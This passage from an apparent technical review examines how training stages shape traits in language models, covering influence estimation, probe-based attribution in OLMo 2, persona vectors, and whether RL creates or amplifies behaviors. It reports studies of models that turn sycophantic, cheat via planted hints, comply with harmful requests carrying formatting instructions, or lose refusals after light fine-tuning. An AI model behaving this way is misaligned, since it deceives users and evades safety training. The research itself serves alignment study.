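After n steps it is (1 − ηh)ⁿδ. The table shows how much of the original displacement remains after 300 steps.

| Learning rate × curvature | Displacement left after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 74% |
| 0 | 100% |
| −0.01 | About 20 times the original |

The last row describes a loss that curves downward, like the top of a hill, so two nearby runs move apart.

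In a real model with billions of parameters, curvature differs by direction. It is high in directions where the later data constrain the model tightly, so a later stage can erase what an earlier stage taught in those directions and leave other parts intact. This may be why the effect of pretraining on text about well-behaved AIs survived SFT and DPO on largely unrelated data in Tice and colleagues' experiments, although they did not measure curvature.

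Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every step. Bae and colleagues knew of no one who had done it on a model larger than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. A segment of K steps multiplies a displacement by exp(−ηKH), which is close to (1 − ηh)ᴷ in the one-parameter case. Six checkpoints were enough for most of their experiments. With a single segment, SOURCE is close to the ordinary influence function.

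To test SOURCE on staged training, Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers on one dataset and then another, for instance on digits rotated by four different angles and then by a fifth. They used SOURCE and other methods to predict how removing parts of the first dataset would change the final model, and compared the predictions with retrained models. SOURCE was more accurate than influence functions, which had to pool the two datasets. However, the two-stage tests used only images, and the largest model in the study was a version of GPT-2 with 120 million parameters. In the single-stage tests, every method became much less accurate when only one example was removed.

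### Scoring a whole stage

In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang and colleagues apply unrolling to whole stages. They compare the model with a hypothetical one that skipped a stage's updates, much as a medical trial compares treated patients with untreated ones.

The calculation begins with a single training step. Besides the parameters θ, it tracks the velocity v, a running total of recent gradients that the optimizer uses to smooth its updates. A step changes both by some amount, Δθ and Δv. Each later step then transforms these differences according to

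Δv′ = (H + λI)Δθ + μΔv,

Δθ′ = Δθ − ηΔv′,

where H is the curvature at that later step, λ the weight decay (a constant pull of the parameters toward zero) and μ the share of the old velocity that carries over. Zhang and colleagues call the matrix that performs this update a propagator. Without weight decay or velocity, it reduces to the factor 1 − ηh from the one-parameter example.

Multiplying the propagators of all later steps gives E_t, the part of step t's displacement that remains in the final parameters. Adding up E_t over the steps in stage S gives the stage embedding, and the estimated effect is

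score(S) = ∇f(θ_final)ᵀ Σ E_t.

Suppose an early stage moved the single parameter by 2 units, and the final model's trait score rises by 10 points per unit. If 5% of the displacement survives the later stages, the early stage's score is 2 × 0.05 × 10 = 1 point. If the later stages had no curvature, all of the displacement would survive and the score would be 20 points.

The embedding depends on the training run, not the test, so a researcher can compute it once and reuse it. For example, they could score the embedded SFT stage for sycophancy and then for blackmail, computing only a new gradient and a dot product each time. The trait must be measured by a smooth function of the parameters, such as the probability of a flattering answer. A judge's verdict on a sampled conversation doesn't qualify, at least without further work.

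The method can sum scores over steps only because it treats effects as linear. The scores of two stages therefore also add up, even when their true effects do not. In the earlier example of redundant causes, removing either the villainous stories or the harsh reward alone lowered the blackmail rate by 2 points, while removing both lowered it by 38. A linear method that estimated each single removal correctly would predict a drop of only 4 points from removing both.

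### Why early stages are the hardest to score

Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound on the error in the estimated final state:

error ≤ (L D² / 2Λ) · e^(2ηΛ(K − t₁)).

D is the combined size of the stage's updates, and L measures how quickly the curvature changes as the parameters move. Λ limits how fast a displacement can grow, η is the highest learning rate, and K − t₁ is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training.

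The bound grows with the square of D because the method measures curvature along the path that training took, and those measurements apply less the farther the model would have moved from that path if the stage had been skipped. The bound grows even faster with the number of remaining steps, which is in the exponent. If ηΛ is 0.01, the exponential factor is about 400 for a stage that begins 300 steps before the end of training and about 10²⁶ for one that begins 3,000 steps before the end.

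A bound that large guarantees nothing, but the actual error may be far smaller because displacements can shrink as well as grow. The proof also estimates the distance between the two runs using only the linear part of its growth. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to what makes an estimate unreliable than as a strict limit. It suggests that estimates are least reliable for pretraining, because that stage comes first and makes the largest changes.

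### Comparisons with actual retraining

To check the scores, Zhang and colleagues trained models in three stages, then retrained them, skipping one stage each time. The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual effects across test inputs.

| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, rotated differently in each stage | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CelebA, photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
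| CivilComments, online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays from three countries | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

In the CelebA results, the first stage is the hardest to estimate, as the error bound suggests. In the X-ray results, however, the last stage has the lowest correlation, so how early a stage comes is evidently not the only thing that affects how hard it is to estimate.

A high correlation means that the method identifies which inputs a stage affected most, but its estimates can still be the wrong size. An estimate that doubled every effect would have a correlation of 1, so the correlation can't show whether SFT raised sycophancy by 5 points or 20.

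An experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to tracing a trait. Models trained to detect toxic comments can learn to associate toxicity with mentions of a religious or racial group. The researchers divided the training of one such model into ten stages and scored each for how much it taught the model to detect mentions of Christians. This tendency weakened when they retrained the model without the three highest-scoring stages and strengthened when they left out the two with negative scores.

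These models and datasets are small. The CelebA and X-ray stages used 1,000 images each. The comment classifier was an already pretrained version of Google's Gemma 3, so the experiment scored only fine-tuning stages. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a full propagator would have about 2 × 10²⁰ entries. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate the curvature and suggest treating each layer separately or using only the last one. They leave open whether the method works for the pretraining of large language models.

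The method also needs a complete record of training. Its derivation covers a simpler optimizer than AdamW, which is commonly used to train language models and scales each parameter's update separately. *ExPLAIND* (2026) derives scores for individual steps under AdamW and uses them to show which layers learned the most at different times in EuroLLM's pretraining. RL needs different estimators because skipping an earlier stage would also change the data that the model generates during RL.

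### Influence that changes sign

The same training example can help a model at one point in training and hurt it at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Early on, training on "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow", because both are animals. Once the network starts to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" raises the loss on "sparrow". The influence peaks around the time the network learns the distinction.

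Lee and colleagues estimate influence at a checkpoint by sampling many slightly different versions of its parameters. If versions with a lower loss on "dog" also tend to have a lower loss on "sparrow", training on "dog" is helping the model with "sparrow". This method avoids inverting the Hessian and does not require training to have reached a minimum. Retraining without "dog" produced a pattern over time similar to the estimates. Removing an example for only a short window of training had the largest effect when the window coincided with the estimated peak of the example's influence.

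Something similar happens in Pythia, a family of language models with published pretraining checkpoints. Very early in training, learning to predict opening delimiters, such as brackets, helps the model predict closing ones, and vice versa. Soon, as the model learns to tell them apart, learning one kind makes it worse at predicting the other. These measurements are of the loss on individual tokens, so they don't show that a document's influence on a trait like sycophancy also reverses.

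If a document's influence reversed during training, methods that add up influence over a whole run could hide it. Suppose a document raises a trait score by 5 points through its early appearances and lowers it by 5 through its later ones. The total is zero, which is the correct effect of removing the document from the whole run. But a developer who dropped it only from the later part of training would see the trait increase. Zhang and colleagues' scores for separate steps could reveal such a reversal, while the score for the stage could not.

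### Attribution with only the final model

Unrolling needs checkpoints, and outsiders often have only the finished model. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that attribution should then measure how sensitive the finished model is to a training example, rather than how much the example contributed during training, which someone able to rerun training could measure.

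Wei and colleagues propose measuring a model's sensitivity to a training example by training the final model further, once on the full dataset and once without that example, and comparing the two resulting models. They repeat this with up to 100 random orderings of the data and average the results. They also show mathematically that several gradient methods, including influence functions, approximate this procedure.

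Comparing the gradients of training and test examples could closely approximate the effect of a little further training, but the approximation got worse as training continued. Influence functions were more consistent but never as accurate as gradient comparison at its best. All of the approximations were considerably worse for image and text models than for small networks trained on tabular data.

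A finished model's sensitivity to an example can differ greatly from the effect the example had during training. A model that has fully learned an example has almost no gradient left on it, so further training with or without the example makes little difference, even if the model learned something important from it. A researcher can also measure sensitivity to text that the model has never seen. If a finished model's sycophancy responds strongly to a set of preference pairs, there is reason to expect that more training on them would change the trait, but the response is not evidence that the model became sycophantic during preference optimization.

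### Finding the responsible data with a probe

After a checkpoint comparison points to one stage, a researcher may want to know which of that stage's data are responsible. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, traces a behavior that arises in the DPO stage of OLMo 2 7B to the training data responsible for it. After SFT, the model refuses to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, even if the user adds "no more than 50 words". After DPO, it tends to comply with harmful requests that include such a formatting instruction. Both checkpoints refuse without the instruction.

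The method compares activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered. They ran both responses through the SFT checkpoint, averaged the activations over each response and subtracted one average from the other:

b = activations(DPO response) − activations(SFT response).

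The probe is the mean of b over the 150 requests. Adding it to the SFT model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests, but again only when the requests included a formatting instruction.

Each preference pair in the DPO data gets a vector of the same kind, the activations for the preferred response minus those for the rejected one. The researchers ranked all 378,000 pairs by how closely their vectors matched the probe's direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The bottom-ranked pairs taught the opposite, so the dataset was training the model in both directions.

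A high rank shows only that a pair resembles the change in behavior. To find out whether the pairs caused that change, Xiao and Aranguri edited the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They measured harmful responses on 120 prompts from real conversations with chatbots.

| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
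| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from 4 of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

The 63% is a but-for effect of the removed pairs, measured against a model retrained on the full dataset. The 78% overstates how much of the behavior those pairs produced, because the swapped pairs also teach the model to refuse. It may still be more useful to a developer who wants to fix the problem, although swapping also slightly lowered the model's math score. The result for the four models is consistent with Blank and colleagues' finding that much of Olmo 3's sycophancy depended on which models wrote the preference pairs.

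Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the pairs with a gradient method and with a language model that judged how toxic each response was. Both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs, but the probe did best when they removed 30,000. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the full dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

Filtering worked here because about 8% of the pairs accounted for most of the behavior, and it can fail when a trait such as sycophancy is spread thinly across the data. The conclusion that DPO was the right stage to examine came from comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints, since the probe can't show this. The experiment did not test whether the model would still have learned the behavior from the same pairs after different pretraining or SFT.

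## Following internal representations through later training

The probe that traced OLMo 2's harmful compliance to its preference data was a direction in the model's activations. Researchers can also look for such directions in earlier checkpoints, including ones that don't yet show the trait. Finding one in a base model may or may not show that pretraining instilled the trait and later stages only brought it out, depending on what those stages did with the representation.

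### Directions, steering and matched features

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. The activation h is the value of this list at a given layer. The model's next token depends on the activation at the last position, which can use information from the activations at all earlier positions.

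Researchers usually find a direction for a trait by subtracting average activations, as Xiao and Aranguri did for their probe:

v = mean(h on text with the trait) − mean(h on text with the opposite).

Researchers can use the direction v as a probe, by checking whether an activation's position along v predicts the trait. They can also steer the model, by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it generates text. A probe can predict the trait from information the model never uses, so steering is the better test of whether a direction can affect behavior. To compare directions from two checkpoints, researchers often use the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

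Unlike this approach, a crosscoder doesn't require choosing a trait in advance. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct the activations of two or more checkpoints from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint. If the vector for one checkpoint is close to zero, the feature is probably absent from that checkpoint, although the penalty that keeps most features inactive can also erase a weak feature that was there. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to Pythia checkpoints from 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens into pretraining. More abstract features, such as a detector for nouns formed from verbs, replaced features that detected particular tokens.

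### Persona directions in early pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so the researchers described a character instead. One prompt described Alex as someone who wants to cause suffering, another as ethical and helpful, and the model continued a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". The researchers used a judge model to keep only coherent continuations that showed the intended character.

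To steer a model, they changed its activations at one layer by

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖,

where μ is the typical length of an activation in the steered model and c sets the size of the push relative to it. Without μ, the same push could be strong at one checkpoint and weak at another, because activations change greatly in size during pretraining.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, since the method needs a checkpoint that can write coherent text. The effect of steering toward evil leveled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Directions from very early checkpoints still steered the finished Instruct model, although later ones worked better. The earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the direction for the same trait at the end of pretraining. (Two random directions in a space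 of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.)

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume", mostly at DPO. But at DPO they measured a drop in the effect of steering the model toward evil or sycophancy by a fixed amount, which is different from how often the model shows the trait unprompted. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B dropped correct answers more often at the same stage. A model can evidently become harder to steer toward one form of sycophancy while showing more of another.

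The results were broadly similar in Apertus 8B, whose earliest available checkpoint is 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The exception was the evil direction, which had almost no effect on Apertus's Instruct version when it was extracted before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens.

Olmo 3 also has more than one evil direction. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the character descriptions with dialogues or stories, they obtained directions whose cosine similarities to one another were below 0.5, and steering with any of them could make the model more evil. Successful steering with an old direction therefore doesn't prove that the finished model normally uses it.

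### Reuse, rewriting and suppression

A later training stage can reuse an earlier representation by connecting it to a new trigger, such as the chat format. It can also rewrite the representation, so that the behavior depends on a different direction, or leave the representation in place and suppress its expression. Trait scores alone don't distinguish these cases, but interventions on the model can.

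| What the later stage did | Evidence for it | What it implies about "instilled" |
|---|---|---|
| Reused the representation with a new trigger | Components that already worked in the base model produce the trait when the new trigger is present | The earlier stage supplied the components. The trait first appears under the new trigger in the later stage, which may have a large but-for effect without being sufficient |
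| Rewrote it | The old direction no longer steers the model, but a newly extracted one does | The later stage may be sufficient, and the earlier one may have little but-for effect. Only retraining can confirm either |
| Suppressed it | The old direction still steers the model, and the trait returns after a little training that does not teach it | The trait first appeared earlier. The later stage has a negative but-for effect, and its leverage may not last |

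The evidence for reuse is clearest for misleading cues such as "I think the answer is B". In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked for the responsible attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. They replaced a head's output at the point of answering with its output on the same question without the cue. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, doing this to eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. Gupta and colleagues also copied the base model's weights for some of these heads into the post-trained model, both those that determine which tokens a head attends to and those that determine what it passes on. The post-trained model followed cues about as often as before, so its behavior did not depend on post-training's changes to those weights.

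Gupta, Zhang and Jin then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, the resulting model followed cues at least as often as the Tülu 3 SFT model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads identified in Meta's Instruct model accounted for 54% to 73% of the changed answers. Some of the effect appeared without fine-tuning. On questions where a post-trained model followed the cue, placing eight generic dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate of following it from 22% to 69%. In a separate test, the same texts had no such effect without user and assistant labels.

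In this case SFT has a large but-for effect on cue-following in chat format, even though none of its 200 examples contains the behavior. A developer therefore couldn't find the cause by searching the SFT data for sycophantic answers to remove.

Later training stages can also strengthen the components they reuse. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The two versions shared seven of the ten attention heads that most strongly carry the user's opinion and nine of the ten that retrieve the answer. But the tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had more than twice the effect that the same heads had in the base model.

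### Looking for a trait's basis with another model's answers

An earlier study by Gupta and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Most base models in that study changed too few answers to yield a direction of their own, so the researchers labeled each prompt by whether the post-trained model had given in to the cue. They then ran the same prompts through the base model and tested whether its activations separated the two groups. They measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a prompt from one group ranks above a prompt from the other, where 0.5 is chance. Because differences in question difficulty could also separate the groups, they repeated the test without the cue and subtracted the result.

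The difference was only 0.01 to 0.09 in four of the five model families, and the base models' directions had cosines of 0.04 to 0.10 with those of the post-trained models. Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning largely shapes the susceptibility, amplifying the signal three- to fivefold. However, that figure compares the base models' scores after subtraction with the post-trained models' margin over chance, without subtraction. When both are measured against chance, the scores for a user's suggested answer were 0.20 above chance in base models and 0.33 above chance after post-training. For the other cues, the base models' signal was weak, at about 0.04 above chance compared with 0.23 after post-training.

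Because the labels are borrowed from another model, the test measures whether a base model's activations predict which questions that other model will give in on. Huang and Cai's comparison of siblings suggests that post-training changes which questions a model gives in on, so a base model could have a working mechanism for following cues and still fail the test.

The prompts were also formatted for the post-trained models. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that four of six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, which left few correct answers for a cue to change. In plain text, base models often followed cues, and post-training reduced cue-following in four of the six families. Format therefore explains much of the conflict with the results of Yao and colleagues, whose simpler prompts were less sensitive to format.

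### A direction that survived and one that did not

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) applied directions found in base models to their post-trained versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction separating true statements from false ones survived post-training. A probe built on the base model classified statements in the Instruct model about as accurately as the Instruct model's own probe, differing by less than 4 points on six datasets. The base model's direction also steered the Instruct model's judgments about as well as the Instruct model's own direction.

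The refusal direction, which the researchers found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, transferred poorly. The table shows how often the Instruct model refused after they removed a direction from its activations or added one. The SFT model here is Tülu 3, which was trained from the same base model as the Instruct model but is not one of its earlier checkpoints.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
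|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

Adding the base model's direction to the base model raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. From that result alone, a researcher could conclude that refusal came from pretraining, although the Instruct model's refusals hardly depend on that direction. Still, later training did not rewrite everything related to refusal, since the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

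A low cosine similarity between a direction at two checkpoints would be weaker evidence of rewriting than this failure to steer, because the direction could shift along with everything around it and keep its function. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that post-training reshapes the whole space of activations. SFT and DPO spread the activations over more dimensions, while RL with verifiable rewards concentrated them in fewer.

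### Whether late changes depend on earlier layers

Researchers often locate the effects of post-training in a model's later layers, which might suggest that it only changes how the model uses an otherwise unchanged computation. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this by joining the early layers of one checkpoint to the late layers of another. At the first token where a base model and its post-trained version disagree, let Y be how strongly the combined model favors the post-trained version's token over the base model's. Replacing the base model's late layers with the post-trained ones has an effect of

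Δ_base = Y(base early, post-trained late) − Y(base early, base late)

after the base model's early layers, and

Δ_post = Y(post-trained early, post-trained late) − Y(post-trained early, base late)

after the post-trained model's. The interaction is Δ_post − Δ_base, the same kind of difference that prevented a division of the blackmail rate between stories and rewards.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model's late layers had an average effect of 2.44 logits (units of log-odds) when they received input from its own early layers (Δ_post). The effect fell to 0.76, less than a third as large, when the input came from the base model's early layers (Δ_base), an interaction of 1.68. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers had about the same effect on math prompts with either input, 3.43 after the base model's early layers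 and 3.28 after its own. The base model's early layers apparently already supplied the input these late layers relied on.

Zhou also tested the effect of a new trigger by fine-tuning pairs of models to give identical responses in four formats, including JSON and reversed text. One model in each pair learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to invented codes such as "DAX". The codes raised the interaction in all six pairs of runs, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. Learning when to give a response can thus change the early layers even if the response is the same, so a researcher who finds a trait in late layers can't assume that the earlier computation is unchanged from pretraining.

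The interaction doesn't show which stage is responsible. In Tülu 3 it rose from 0.46 after SFT to 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 after RL, but Zhou warns against crediting the increases to each stage separately. The measurements also concern single next tokens rather than traits.

### When suppressed traits return

When a behavior comes back too easily for the model to have learned it again, that is the best evidence that a later stage suppressed it without erasing it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made safety-trained models comply with harmful requests, and that 10 safety examples were enough to restore their refusals. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

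Misbehavior can also return after training has suppressed it. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to wrong answers, which raised its cheating rate from 26% to 70%. SFT on 1,000 honest solutions then cut the rate to 6%. The researchers trained the model further, either on the original cheating data or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, and report that SFT often left the behavior easy to reactivate. RL that also rewarded the model for recovering from partly written bad responses usually made the suppression last longer. In Qwen3-4B, however, SFT suppressed cheating more durably against a large amount of renewed training on it.

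Training on unrelated data is the only direct test of whether a trait survived, because training on more cheating examples could teach the trait from scratch. To interpret a test that uses cheating examples, a researcher should give the same examples to a model that never cheated and compare how quickly the two models learn to cheat.

If light fine-tuning quickly brings back a trait, that doesn't show which training stage produced it, unless researchers planted the trait themselves. For example, a habit of flattery that reappears after DPO could have come from pretraining or SFT. Repeating the same fine-tuning on the base and SFT checkpoints would help distinguish these possibilities.

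A similar ambiguity affects studies of lost knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) counted questions that models answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. Across nearly 30 pairs of models, the losses were mostly low to moderate, and the researchers caution that some may be failures to draw out an answer the model still has.

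### From a representation to an origin

The transfer of early directions, the reuse of attention heads and the return of suppressed traits all make it plausible that pretraining supplies much of what later behavior is built from. This is a weaker claim than saying pretraining instilled the behavior.

A base model has to represent evil to predict text by and about evil people, so finding a direction for evil in it doesn't show that pretraining made the model evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found their directions using continuations about a character named Alex, and the directions separate a cruel Alex from a kind one. The same direction with its sign reversed points toward kindness, so its presence is no more evidence that pretraining made the model evil than that it made the model good.

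Steering shows how a model behaves when a researcher pushes it along a direction, which may differ from how it behaves otherwise. Without steering, the fully pretrained Olmo 3 scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil across the three types of prompt, and steering raised that by about 13 points. The base model could represent and produce the trait, but by this measure it hardly had the trait.

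Models also represent information that their answers don't reflect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether statements were true, including negated ones. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model's activations, yet several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them. These models had learned the representation in pretraining but only learned to use it in their answers during post-training.

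In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled examples of human and AI-written news to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model became better at identifying AI-written newspaper and textbook passages. On chat messages, however, it tended to rate the human ones as more likely to be AI-written. Probe results on the texts themselves changed little, so a small amount of later data had determined how the model used what it already represented.

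A direction in a base model is therefore mainly evidence of where a trait's content came from. It doesn't establish that the model already had the trait, or that pretraining is sufficient to produce it. It also doesn't establish a but-for effect, since almost any large corpus includes cruel and flattering people, and a model trained on a different corpus might form much the same direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that developers should intervene in pretraining, especially its earliest stages, because the representations form then. But Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples late worked nearly as well as adding them early, so developers can evidently still influence a trait after its representation forms.

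The same team's four models would allow a more direct test of what pretraining text contributes. A researcher could extract a direction for misaligned behavior from each base model, swap the directions between models, and compare the results with each model's misalignment rate after identical post-training. If the directions were interchangeable but the rates still differed, the pretraining text would have affected how readily the models act on the representation rather than whether they have it.

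## Whether reinforcement learning creates a trait or amplifies one

A base model may be able to represent and produce cruelty but hardly ever be cruel, so it can be unclear what a later stage adds. In RL, the model learns from responses it has sampled itself, so what RL adds depends partly on how often the model already showed the behavior, how many responses the developer sampled and how those responses were rewarded.

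### The update

Most RL on language models uses a policy-gradient update. For a group of G responses y₁, …, y_G to a prompt x, it changes the parameters by

Δθ = (η/G) Σ A_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x).

The gradient ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make response y_i more likely, and η is the learning rate. A_i, the advantage, determines how far to move and whether to move toward the response or away from it. A popular method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) sets the advantage by comparing each reward r_i with the rest of its group:

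A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ,

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. If one of eight answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the group gives no update.

The same comparison determines what happens to features that the reward ignores. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show that GRPO strengthens a feature that is more common among a prompt's successful responses than among its failed ones. If n of G responses succeed, and the feature occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the push is proportional to

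k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

Suppose four of eight answers are correct. Three of the correct answers praise the user's question, but only one of the wrong answers does. The difference in praise rates is 3/4 − 1/4, so the update favors praise even though the grader checked only whether the answers were correct. Over many groups, chance imbalances tend to cancel out and consistent ones add up.

### Rates and sampling budgets

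A behavior that appears in none of the responses gets no direct push at all. If it occurs with probability p in each rollout, the chance that N rollouts contain it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN).

| Rate before RL | In 100,000 rollouts | In 10 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 100 occurrences | About 10,000 occurrences |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% chance of at least one | About 100 occurrences |
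| 1 in 1 million | 10% chance of at least one | About 10 occurrences |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01% chance of at least one | 1% chance of at least one |

A behavior with a rate of one in a million is therefore probably out of reach of the smaller run and well within reach of the larger one, although both start from the same model. No rate in the table is zero, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore base the distinction on accessible support, the set of behaviors a model can practically produce within a finite budget. Training that reweights behaviors inside this set elicits them, and training that enlarges the set creates new ones. On this definition, "created" and "amplified" differ by degree, and a bigger budget can change which word applies.

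Once the model has sampled a behavior, its rarity matters much less. RL often includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model p₀. Li and Liu give the distribution that best balances reward R against this penalty:

q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β).

A response that starts out a thousand times less likely than another needs a reward higher by β ln 1,000, or about 6.9β, to become equally likely. One that starts out a million times less likely needs a reward about 13.8β higher. The required reward gap only doubles, but finding the response takes a thousand times as many rollouts.

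The table assumes that the rate stays fixed until the behavior first appears during RL, but every update changes the model that generates the next rollouts. Suppose a deception requires two independent steps, each of which the model takes once in a thousand rollouts, so both occur together once in a million. If the first step also earns reward on its own and RL raises its rate to 50%, the full deception now occurs once in 2,000 rollouts, or about 50 times in 100,000.

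RL can also produce behavior that never occurred in any rollout. The same parameters generate every response, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others, including responses to prompts that were not used in RL. A model rewarded for faking test results in code might become more likely to lie in an email. The sampling calculation sets no limit on this generalization.

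### The debate about abilities

Most of the evidence concerns skills such as mathematics. In 2025, researchers disagreed over whether RL taught models to reason or only made them more consistent. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) recounts the dispute. Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but often lost this lead when both had many attempts. Yuan and colleagues replied with a controlled experiment. They taught a model two functions, f and g, without showing it the combination f(g(x)), then used RL to teach it to combine them.

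Both sides relied on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that solves every problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99%. If RL makes it solve 60% of problems on every attempt and the rest on none, both figures become 60%, so the model has improved greatly as measured by pass@1 but lost ability as measured by pass@256.

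Some later results resemble this on a smaller scale. *What Broke & Why* reports that RL raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points and lowered the best-of-64 figure by about three. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school math problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterward. The starting model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts and succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so correct solutions were not rare before RL.

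*KARL* (2026), on training AI agents, reports evidence that RL can create new abilities. The trained model did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, and it solved some prompts that had previously gone unsolved. The first result doesn't require a new ability. If RL raised the success rate on every task from 5% to 40%, the trained model would succeed within two attempts 64% of the time, and the base model would succeed within sixteen attempts 56% of the time. Giving the base model more attempts would be a better test.

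Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to simplify strings of symbols one step at a time, then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for its output limit. It could solve these only by combining steps into shortcuts, which never appeared in its pretraining data. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 samples per problem. After RL on easier levels, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. They checked every step against the rules and found that valid shortcuts became common only after thousands of updates, once RL had strengthened the ordinary steps.

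Zero successes in about 33,000 samples doesn't rule out an average success rate of, say, one in 20,000, and a long RL run could find and reinforce such rare successes. But the order of events suggests that RL built the solutions up from parts. The arrangement of those parts in the pretraining data also mattered. When the data contained as many simplifying steps as before but fewer of them in unbroken sequences, RL did not produce the same growth in shortcuts. An account of where the shortcuts came from should therefore include both pretraining and RL.

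Qu shows that a low success rate can easily be mistaken for zero. Three small models learned two operations on strings of digits and performed each almost perfectly, but none succeeded in 9,600 attempts at held-out problems that combined the two. The same RL procedure left two of the models at zero and raised the third, Gemma 3 1B, to 48%. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once before RL, with 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000, and a model with that rate would more likely than not fail all 9,600 held-out attempts. Qu concludes that whether RL creates new capabilities is an "ill-posed" question until someone specifies what the starting model can do.

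### Amplifying and replacing

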